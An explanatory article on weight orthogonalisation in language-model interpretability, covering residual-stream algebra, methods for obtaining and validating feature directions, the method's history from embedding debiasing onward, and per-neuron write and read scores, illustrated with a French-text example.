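# Weight orthogonalisation: relating feature directions to the components of a language model

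## Feature directions, the residual stream and removing a direction from weights

Weight orthogonalisation is a method of editing a trained neural network, usually a language model, so that its components can no longer add anything to the network's internal activations along one chosen direction. An activation is a list of numbers that the network computes partway through processing a piece of text. If a direction seems to stand for a concept, such as "this text is in French", a researcher can remove it from the weights, run the edited model and see whether it still continues French text in French. The method is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The edit is a single subtraction applied to some of the network's weight matrices, and understanding why it works requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

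### The residual stream

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

x̃ = x + Attn(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

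The running vector x is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token.

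Because the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and all attention and MLP outputs so far, its dot product with any fixed vector r is the sum of each term's dot product with r. A researcher who finds a large value along r can therefore split it exactly into one contribution from each term.

Every part of the model is connected to the residual stream through weight matrices. A reading matrix takes the stream as its input, and a writing matrix outputs to it.

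| Component | Reads with | Writes with |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | nothing (looks up the token) | embedding matrix, and a positional embedding matrix in models that have one |
| Attention head | query, key and value matrices | its block of the attention output matrix |
| MLP layer | MLP input matrix | MLP output matrix |
| One MLP neuron | its key vector | its value vector |
| Unembedding | unembedding matrix | nothing (produces the scores) |

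An attention head moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier position gets, its value matrix extracts information from each of those positions, and its output matrix adds the weighted mixture to the stream at the current position. Implementations usually stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products. A researcher can therefore edit one head alone.

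The MLP layer comes apart in the same way, into neurons. Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it as a set of keys and values. Leaving out bias terms,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, with aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here kᵢ is the key vector of neuron i, σ is a nonlinear function, and the activation aᵢ grows as the stream matches the key more closely. The neuron adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by aᵢ, to the stream. Only the activations change from one text to the next, because the value vectors are fixed.

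These formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream just before each component reads it. Layer normalisation complicates the algebra, but most of it can be folded into the matrices that read its output.

### Feature directions

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. So researchers look for concepts along any direction in the space. A feature direction is a unit vector r in the residual stream that a researcher takes to represent a concept or behaviour.

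Treating directions as features rests on a conjecture, the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) breaks it into two properties. A network's activations decompose into features that can be understood separately, and each feature corresponds to a direction. An activation with several features present is then a weighted sum, a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …, where each r is a feature's direction and each a is that feature's strength. The features may be complicated functions of the text; only the step from features to activation has to be linear. One reason to expect this is that most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step.

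The hypothesis usually comes with a second idea, superposition, which holds that a model stores more features than its residual stream has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones. Nearly perpendicular directions can overlap slightly, so removing one can also remove a small part of others. If r is the direction for French and an unrelated feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with r, deleting r also deletes 1% of the squared length of that feature's direction. This loss is trivial for one feature, but removing r may affect many features this way.

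Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) give a recent statement of the linear representation hypothesis in *How to track your tangent space*, describing a hidden state as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights. The hidden state for "Paris" might combine vectors for France, capital cities and art, and would probably leave out baseball. Their weaker version also allows features with several dimensions, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week. No single direction r can capture a circle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims rather than a single one. A vector added to an activation and a vector a classifier uses to detect a property are different mathematical objects, even though both are stored as lists of the same length.

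### Projection, steering and ablation

Suppose a toy residual stream has three dimensions, a direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for French text, and an activation x = (2, 1, 4). The dot product rᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2 measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the projection of x onto r, r rᵀx = (1.2, 1.6, 0), which is the part of x that lies along r.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 3r turns x into (3.8, 3.4, 4) and raises its component along r from 2 to 5. Directional ablation subtracts the projection instead:

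x − r rᵀx = (0.8, −0.6, 4)

The dot product of this vector with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the part of x perpendicular to r is unchanged. Steering by −2r would have produced the same vector, but only because x has a component of exactly 2 along r. If the component had been 7, steering would have left 5, and if the activation had no French in it, steering would have left −2, whereas ablation would have left 0 in both cases. Yao and colleagues note that the length of a steering vector affects the result, while ablation depends only on the line along which r points, so r and −r give the same ablation.

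Weight orthogonalisation moves the subtraction from the activations into the weights. Any output of a writing matrix W is a weighted sum of the columns of W (plus a bias, in models that have one, which needs the same treatment). If no column has a component along r, no such sum can have one either. The edit

W′ = W − r rᵀW

applies the ablation formula to every column. A column (2, 1, 4) becomes (0.8, −0.6, 4), and a column (4, −3, 1), which was already perpendicular to r, stays as it was. In an MLP output matrix the columns are the neurons' value vectors, so the edit trims each of those.

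Weight orthogonalisation removes whatever a component writes along the feature direction, whether positive or negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads clear old information from the residual stream by writing its negative. If the removed direction represented French, a component that normally erases French from the stream would lose that ability too.

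### From word embeddings to transformer weights

The subtraction first drew attention in work on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier language software assigned to whole words. Schmidt examined gendered language in a model he had trained on about 14 million reviews of university teachers, in the blog post *Rejecting the gender binary* (October 2015). Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues credit him, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), with independently proposing to remove gender dimensions from embeddings, one for each pair of gendered words.

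Their own method used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News. They took the differences between the vectors in ten pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *woman* and *man*, found that these differences were not parallel, and extracted the direction g that accounted for most of the variation among them. Each word vector w then splits into (w · g)g and a remainder. For words that ought to be neutral, such as *receptionist*, their "neutralize" step applied directional ablation by keeping only the remainder, then rescaled it to unit length. Words like *queen* were left unchanged.

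Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this debiasing removed less than it appeared to. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected the old bias, which could be recovered from them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from data. It trains a linear classifier to detect the property, projects out the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until none can detect the property. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. This kind of erasure gives guarantees only about linear classifiers, and a transformer has many nonlinear parts.

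Earlier work erased information to hide it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead used erasure to test what information a model uses. They removed a property from the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their surroundings, and measured how well it still predicted words. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.65%. A linear classifier could also detect the starts of phrases with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. A property can therefore be easy to detect in a model's activations even if removing it there doesn't affect the output.

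INLP's weakness was that it had to delete too many directions. For the grammatical relations between words it removed 738, and deleting that many at random already cut accuracy to 12.31%, so removing the property itself could lower it only a little further. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation, and derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For part of speech in BERT, this edit removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP.

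The theorem also explains why a simple difference in means (the average activation on one set of examples minus the average on a contrasting set) can serve as a feature direction. Projecting it out makes the two averages equal, so no linear classifier can tell the two sets apart from those activations. LEACE gives the same guarantee but changes the activations less on average, because it accounts for correlations between dimensions. Its projection is generally not the perpendicular one that weight orthogonalisation uses. LEACE remains a standard tool, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses it as its main eraser.

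Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, one layer after another. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older, less precise erasure method raised it to 3.24. The size of the measured causal effect therefore depends heavily on the erasure method, and if they had used only the older one, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

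These methods all change vectors, either a stored table of word embeddings or activations in a running model. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) instead applied projections to a transformer's weights, editing selected MLP layers to weaken the link between stereotyped prompts and gendered pronouns. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (May 2024) projected a small subspace associated with toxic language out of MLP output matrices. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extended the edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream and named it weight orthogonalization. They showed that it is equivalent to ablating the direction throughout the stream while the model runs. Arditi has called it a "nice trick" for implementing ablation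 in the weights.

The practical difference is larger, because an edited model needs no extra code when it runs, and because each writing matrix belongs to a known component, so a researcher can edit some components and leave the rest alone. This makes the method useful for answering three questions. To test whether the direction matters to the behaviour, in the French case, one removes r from every writing matrix and checks whether the model still continues French text in French. To find which components write the direction, one edits a few layers, heads or neurons at a time and sees which edits have an effect. To find what responds to the direction downstream, one removes r from the weights, adds it back by steering, and checks which later heads and neurons change their output.

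## Choosing a direction and checking it before the edit

Each of these experiments depends on r. If r only partly matches what the model uses for French, the edit leaves some of the French in place and deletes part of something else, and a researcher could misread either effect. The four common ways to obtain a direction fail in different ways.

### Four ways to obtain a direction

In this table, x is an activation at one layer of the residual stream.

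| Direction | Formula | What it needs | What it can pick up by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | d = mean of x with the concept − mean of x without it | Two labelled sets of texts | Any other average difference between the sets, such as topic or format |
| Linear probe | the w for which sigmoid(w · x) best predicts the label | Two labelled sets and a training run | Dimensions that help to cancel noise but do not carry the concept |
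| SAE decoder vector | dᵢ in x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ | A trained SAE and a way to pick feature i | A narrower or different concept from the one in the feature's label |
| Trained steering vector | the v that, added to x, maximises Σₜ log P(yₜ given the earlier tokens) | Target texts y, but no contrasting set | Any vector that produces the target text, whether or not the model ever uses it |

The quality of a difference in means depends on how well the two sets match in everything except the feature. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) warns that the difference between emotional and neutral responses may also contain topic, narrative style and the relationships between characters. Formatting can affect the difference too. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found that the chat template (the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the model's) is enough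 to increase disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in eight open models. If all the French texts had a chat template and the English ones had none, the difference would also include a direction for this disclaiming voice.

A probe's weights are trained to tell the two sets apart, so they may not match the direction the model writes. Suppose French adds (2, 0) to a two-dimensional activation, and formality adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). The best probe has weights along (1, −1), because formality then cancels out and French texts always score 2. Projecting that direction out of (2, 0) leaves (1, 1), which has half the squared length of the French signal and lies along the formality direction. If formality is equally common in both sets, the difference in means is (2, 0), and projecting it out removes the whole French signal.

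An SAE has two vectors for each feature. It uses the encoder vector to detect the feature and the decoder vector to add the feature's contribution to the reconstructed activation. The decoder vector is therefore the one to remove from the weights.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. The difference in means and the probe detected concepts about equally well (0.942 and 0.940), but the difference in means steered better, scoring 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2 compared with 0.098 for the probe. Using labelled data to pick SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered their steering score from 0.165 to 0.157. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor performance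 to the quality of the feature labels.

Trained vectors gave both the best and the worst steering. A plain one scored 0.026, while a variant trained to detect and steer at the same time scored 0.543. Prompting the model scored 0.894. These results come from adding a direction, so they are only indirect evidence about which direction to delete. Trained vectors are attractive because they need little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors fitted to one example and one target text, some of which worked on other prompts.

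The texts and token positions used to compute a direction can matter as much as the formula. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the MLP output matrices of a small Qwen model to stop it from looping in mathematics problems. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, and that building this direction from short synthetic pairs, with and without repetition, worked much better than building it from Qwen's real outputs. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that averages over prompt and answer tokens steer well partly because they contain a direction already present at the boundary between the two. Removing that component reduced steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points. Averaging over whole answers may therefore mix what produces the behaviour with what results from it.

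### Subtracting the ordinary mean

A language model's activations share a large common component, so even unrelated activations tend to point in similar directions. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) models an activation as the sum of a behaviour vector, a bias vector present in all activations, and noise. Averaging over examples of the behaviour removes the noise but keeps the bias, so the method subtracts the average of ordinary activations to remove the bias.

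A difference in means already contains such a subtraction, but the bias cancels only if both sets contain the same amount of it. Let m be the ordinary mean activation and f the feature. If the two averages are s₊m + f and s₋m, then

d = (s₊ − s₋)m + f

Since m is long, even a small mismatch between s₊ and s₋ can leave a sizeable piece of it in d. The correction projects that piece out, using the unit vector m̂ = m/‖m‖:

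d′ = d − m̂ m̂ᵀd

Suppose the ordinary mean is m = (6, 8), which has length 10, so m̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The average activation is (6, 8) on English texts and (3.2, 12.6) on French texts. The difference is d = (−2.8, 4.6), and its dot product with m̂ is −1.68 + 3.68 = 2. Subtracting 2m̂ = (1.2, 1.6) gives d′ = (−4, 3), or (−0.8, 0.6) as a unit vector. Ablating d′ leaves the average English activation unchanged, whereas ablating the uncorrected d would remove a component of length 3.7 from it, even though the English texts contain no French.

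*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports damage of this sort. Ablating a direction at one layer wiped out the model's performance on both the target class and the other classes. It also led to very high perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. A direction containing much of the ordinary mean would have this effect, though other faults could also cause it.

Projecting out the corrected direction d′ instead of d leaves the two averages unequal, so the guarantee from *LEACE* does not hold. In the example, the French and English averages still differ by (1.2, 1.6). If that difference comes from a mismatch between the sets, it should stay. But if the model stores part of French along m, the correction keeps part of the feature that the edit was supposed to remove.

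A broader version removes several directions at once. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they took the average activation and subtracted the average across emotions. These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they collected activations on neutral text, found the main directions that together explained half the variance in those activations, and projected these directions out of the emotion vectors. Their qualitative findings also held without this projection.

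Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, applied the same clean-up to eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models. It improved emotion recognition but did not consistently improve predictions of whether a text was positive or negative. They warn that the clean-up may discard useful signal, and they report raw and cleaned directions side by side. Reporting both is sensible for weight edits too.

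Removing what feature directions have in common does not guarantee that their effects will separate. In a speech model, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) projected the main shared component out of four emotion directions. At one layer, the cosine between the angry and happy directions fell from 0.69 to −0.56, but steering still did not fully separate the emotions.

### One direction or several

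These methods give a new vector at every layer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), for instance, computed one for each of 171 emotions at each of 46 layers. This makes sense for reading activations, since the model may store a concept differently at different depths, but it causes a problem for weight orthogonalisation. Suppose a researcher removes r₁₀ from everything layer 10 writes and r₁₁ from everything layer 11 writes. Layer 10 can still write along r₁₁, and that contribution stays in the residual stream. To keep a direction out of the stream at every depth, the researcher must remove that same direction from every matrix that writes to the stream.

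The usual solution, which *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes for directional ablation, is to compute a candidate direction at each layer, select one, and remove it everywhere. Khan and colleagues, for example, measured how well each layer's directions recognised emotions in two datasets. They averaged each score with those of the neighbouring layers, then ranked the layers mainly by the lower of their two scores. They selected layer 14 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger. They did this without looking at the sentiment results they were going to report, so the choice could not inflate those results.

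If one direction captures too little of a feature, a researcher can remove a subspace instead. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the edit is W′ = W − QQᵀW. The directions could come from different layers, from related concepts, or from a feature with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested the removal of single directions and of a subspace from activations. Removing the span of six emotion vectors reduced accuracy at recognising emotions in one set of face photographs from 0.993 to 0.814, and removing single directions reduced it less. The model evidently also used information outside the span.

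Removing a larger subspace also removes more unrelated information, as happened when INLP removed 738 dimensions in *Amnesic Probing*. The effect should therefore be compared with that of removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Even that comparison may be unfair, because an emotion subspace and a random one of equal dimension can contain very different shares of the activation, so Khan and colleagues also matched the size of the change that each removal made.

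### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

Their results also show a large gap, like the one in *Amnesic Probing*, between what a probe can detect and what the model uses. A classifier given only eight numbers per tweet, the tweet's projections on the emotion directions, predicted sentiment with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Removing the whole emotion subspace lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing matched random subspaces did. On film reviews the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They removed the subspace at only one layer, so later layers may have rebuilt some of the information.

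The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens and makes its prediction from an additional one, the CLS token. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, up to ten per image, until it made no errors. They used linear probes to measure how well the count could be decoded from each kind of token. To see which tokens affected the answer, they used activation patching, copying a token's activation from one image into the model's run on another and checking whether the answer changed.

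In the middle layers, probes read the total count poorly from a patch containing an object. But copying such a patch's activations from an image with two objects into the matching patch of an image with one made the model answer two. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token also passed 90% by the middle layers, although copying its activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

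The model is small, the images are artificial, and "poorly" here refers to the accuracy of a linear probe. The middle-layer patches may also carry some intermediate signal instead of the count. In one test with three objects, copying the rectangle's patch into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. Even so, a researcher who probed the object patches at every layer and took the direction from the layer with the most accurate probe would have chosen a layer where those patches no longer affect the answer.

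### Hewitt's multi-purpose vectors

Adding a direction r may make a model write French without r being the French feature. Steering seems to give better evidence than probing because it changes what the model does, but Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives two reasons not to identify a feature this way. He tests the assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

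In the first experiment, he used gradient descent to train a single vector v and four strengths. Adding v at each strength steers a language model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. In the second, he trained two vectors that each steer well towards a different task, and their sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. The nonlinear response of MLP neurons could explain the first result. A small push along v may activate some neurons, and a larger push may activate others that override them.

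Steering at one strength therefore can't show what a direction stands for at other strengths. This matters for weight orthogonalisation, which removes a direction at every strength. If a model used one direction for four purposes, removing it would damage all four, and a researcher who tested only sentiment would miss the damage to the other three.

A defender of approximate linearity can reasonably reply that Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors. Gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a point where the later layers behave oddly, and that point need not resemble any activation that ordinary text produces. The defender can limit the claim to the activations and strengths that actually occur. Hewitt anticipates this objection. He sees no reason to call differences in means or SAE vectors more natural, notes that trained vectors steer better, and invites anyone who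 disagrees to define "natural" precisely.

One possible definition, based on weight orthogonalisation, is that a direction is natural for a behaviour if the model's own components write along it on ordinary text and removing it from their weights impairs the behaviour. If removing v from every writing matrix did not impair any of the four tasks, v would be a direction that the later layers respond to but the model does not use for those tasks.

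The second experiment may be consistent with linear features. Suppose there are three perpendicular features f₁, f₂ and f₃, and each produces its behaviour once its strength passes 0.8. The vector f₁ − f₂ + 0.5f₃ triggers only the first behaviour, and −f₁ + f₂ + 0.5f₃ triggers only the second. Their sum is f₃, which triggers only the third. The features add linearly here, and the result would seem to contradict this only if we mistook the two steering vectors for features. Whether Hewitt's vectors decompose in this way is an empirical question.

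Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, take a similar position. They keep a fixed direction for each concept but let the directions overlap, so the difference between two activations is a sum of many concepts' contributions. A steering vector averaged over many texts then deviates somewhat from the ideal direction for any particular text. A researcher can estimate the size of this deviation but cannot tell from the difference vectors whether it will help or hinder the target concept. This would explain why one global direction works on some inputs and fails on others.

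Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. But his results undermine the inference that a vector is the model's French feature because it steers for French.

### Several vectors for one behaviour

Many vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that more than one vector fits the same observations. To first order, adding a small vector u to an activation changes the output scores by Ju, where J is a matrix of derivatives. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v leaves this change the same, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. The argument ignores higher-order effects. J also differs between prompts, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

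Their experiments used five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector perpendicular to v changed trait scores by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. They also compared the difference in means with the main direction of variation in the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two directions had a cosine of −0.54, but steering with them produced scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. However, the gap could be small because neither vector had much effect.

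Other work suggests the same. In 2024, jacob g w reported finding multiple steering vectors that produce very similar behaviour in one model. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features. The feature for the right concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Some of these misses may be due to the SAEs, given the problems with SAE labels in *AXBENCH*.

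Vectors that are interchangeable for steering are usually not interchangeable for ablation. Suppose later layers use only the first of two coordinates. Steering with (1, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 1), but ablating them from the activation (4, 2) gives different results. Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), which removes all of the signal that later layers use. Ablating (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), which keeps a quarter of it. A direction that steers perfectly may therefore still be the wrong one to ablate.

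### Checks before the edit

A few quick checks catch many bad directions before anyone edits the weights. The direction should first predict the concept in texts that weren't used to fit it. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) tested 23 emotion directions this way, using 40 new stories per emotion. The correct emotion ranked 3.9th on average, compared with 12th expected by chance. The test is more informative when it includes difficult negatives, which are texts that lack the concept but resemble texts that have it. Wu and colleagues included texts that use a related word in another sense, and a test of a French direction could include Italian texts and English articles about France.

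The direction should also come out much the same when fitted separately on two halves of the data. The cosine between the two estimates shows how much of each is noise. If the noise in each half is independent and roughly perpendicular to the true direction, a cosine of c between the halves implies that the estimate from all the data has a cosine of √(2c/(1 + c)) with the true direction. For c = 0.8, the cosine with the true direction is 0.94, and ablating the estimate leaves about 11% of the true direction's squared length. For c = 0.2, the cosine with the true direction is 0.58, and 67% remains. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.2 between the halves is far above chance but still much too low for an edit.

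*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions and when the two sets of activations are well separated. Gao and colleagues caution that separation does not consistently predict how well steering works across settings.

Neither check will reveal a confound present throughout the dataset. If every French example has a chat template, both halves will yield the template direction, and it will predict the held-out labels very well. Only testing on new kinds of prompts will expose the problem. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concluded that steering vectors needed more work before they would generalise reliably, so transfer has to be tested for each direction. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion directions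 on unrelated documents and on prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. They also changed only a number in a prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller someone had taken, to check that the directions respond to meaning and not just to particular words.

The new prompts should elicit the behaviour that the edit is meant to change. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of extracting a risk-taking direction in four models. It found that the directions controlling the appetite for risk that the models reported were largely separate from those controlling how much risk they took in a task. Similarly, a direction fitted on questions about French could fail on prompts that the model has to continue in French.

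## Reading the weights to see which components write or use a direction

Once a direction r has passed these checks, a researcher can compare it with the model's weights before changing any of them. The comparison takes one multiplication per weight matrix and needs no input text. It scores each component on how strongly it can write along r or how strongly it responds to r.

### Write scores and read scores

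For an MLP layer with output matrix W, the product rᵀW is a row containing one write score per neuron. Neuron i's write score, rᵀvᵢ, is the amount it adds along r per unit of activation. For example, if the toy French direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and three neurons have value vectors (2, 1, 4), (4, −3, 1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0), their write scores are 2, 0 and 0.5. Dividing each score by the length of the value vector gives cosines of 0.44, 0 and 1. The third neuron writes only along the French direction, while the first writes four times as much along it for the same activation but also writes a good deal in other directions.

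The edit W′ = W − r rᵀW uses the same row of write scores, rᵀW. It subtracts r times the column's write score from each column, so the scores can be used to predict how far the edit will move each value vector. The direction r can come from any of the usual methods, including an SAE. PISCES, an editing method from 2025, uses SAE features to select neurons.

An attention head writes through a whole block of the attention output matrix, W_O, so rᵀW_O is a list of numbers, often 128, that mean little individually. Multiplying by the head's value matrix gives a vector in the residual stream, rᵀW_O W_V, that is easier to interpret. Its dot product with an earlier token's activation is what the head would write along r if it attended only to that token. If this vector points along r, the head copies French from earlier tokens to the current one, and if it points the opposite way, the head erases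 French. If it points along a direction for accented letters, the head turns evidence about spelling into a French signal.

A neuron's read score is kᵢ · r, where kᵢ is its key vector. It measures how much the neuron's input rises when the stream gains one unit along r. For a head, W_Q r, W_K r and W_V r show how strongly r enters its queries, keys and values. A large W_K r affects attention only if the queries line up with it, because the attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by r gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a good French direction should put French words near the top. In models with layer normalisation, the researcher folds its fixed scaling into the reading matrices before computing these scores.

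Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two key vectors, and so two read scores, and its activation is a product of two terms. This activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds a positive multiple of −vᵢ to the stream. A neuron with a negative write score may therefore be one of the main sources of the French direction.

### How large a score chance produces

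Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will line up with any direction by chance. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. The largest of N such cosines is usually a little below √(2 ln N) standard deviations. For 350,000 neurons this is 5.05 standard deviations, so the best match will have a cosine of nearly 0.08 even if no neuron is related to r. This value changes little with the number of neurons. Qwen3-8B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, has 442,368 neurons according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, and the same calculation again gives about 0.08.

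A cut-off that looks strict may admit many neurons by chance. Among 350,000 random neurons, about 480 would have a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05. Heads need a higher baseline because a head with 128 internal dimensions can write anywhere in a 128-dimensional subspace. The best cosine it can reach with a random direction is about √(128/4096), or 0.18, which would be remarkable for a neuron.

Chance matches are usually larger with real weights than with random ones, because value vectors tend to crowd into some parts of the space. A direction estimated from activations will lie mostly in the same parts, because activations are sums of what neurons and heads have written. If r and the value vectors were effectively spread over only 400 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.05, and the best chance match among 350,000 neurons would be about 0.25. A researcher who kept the limit of 0.08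 from the formula for 4,096 dimensions would mistake tens of thousands of chance matches for French neurons.

A better baseline is each neuron's scores on a few hundred other directions from the same model, computed in the same way as r but for unrelated concepts or from texts with shuffled labels. A French neuron's score for French should stand out from its scores on these other directions. Including German and Spanish directions also shows whether the neuron writes French in particular or foreign-language text in general.

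Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue for such baselines in general in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Picking the best of 350,000 neurons without a baseline repeats that mistake. They point out that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights, and want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative.

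### What a component writes on real text

A neuron's output weights can align with r far better than chance even if the neuron is never active on French text. Multiplying its write score by its activation gives the amount it writes along r on a given input. If component u adds the vector c_u(x) to the stream on input x, its contribution along r is rᵀc_u(x), which for a neuron is aᵢ(x) rᵀvᵢ. The next table shows four invented neurons.

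| Neuron | Write score | Mean activation, French | Mean activation, English | Mean contribution, French | French minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| D | −0.30 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Neuron A has the highest write score but contributes almost nothing. Neuron C contributes the most on French text, but it contributes just as much on English text, so it doesn't help distinguish the two. Neurons B and D produce the difference between French and English text, and D has both a negative write score and a negative activation.

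The residual stream is a sum, so if r is the difference in means d at some layer, scaled to unit length, the differences in the last column for all earlier components add up exactly to the length of d. A researcher can therefore calculate what share of the French signal comes from each component, and how many neurons it takes to account for, say, 90% of it.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, use contributions of this kind to choose which components to edit. They wanted to stop irrelevant information in mathematics problems from misleading reasoning models. For each model they collected 20 pairs of problems, an original and a version with an irrelevant condition added, keeping only pairs where the model solved the original but failed on the altered version. They then extracted two directions at every layer. For the token-level direction, they ran the model over the same reasoning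 text under both prompts and compared activations at the positions where its predictions differed most. For the sequence-level direction, they compared average activations over whole answers the model had written separately for each version.

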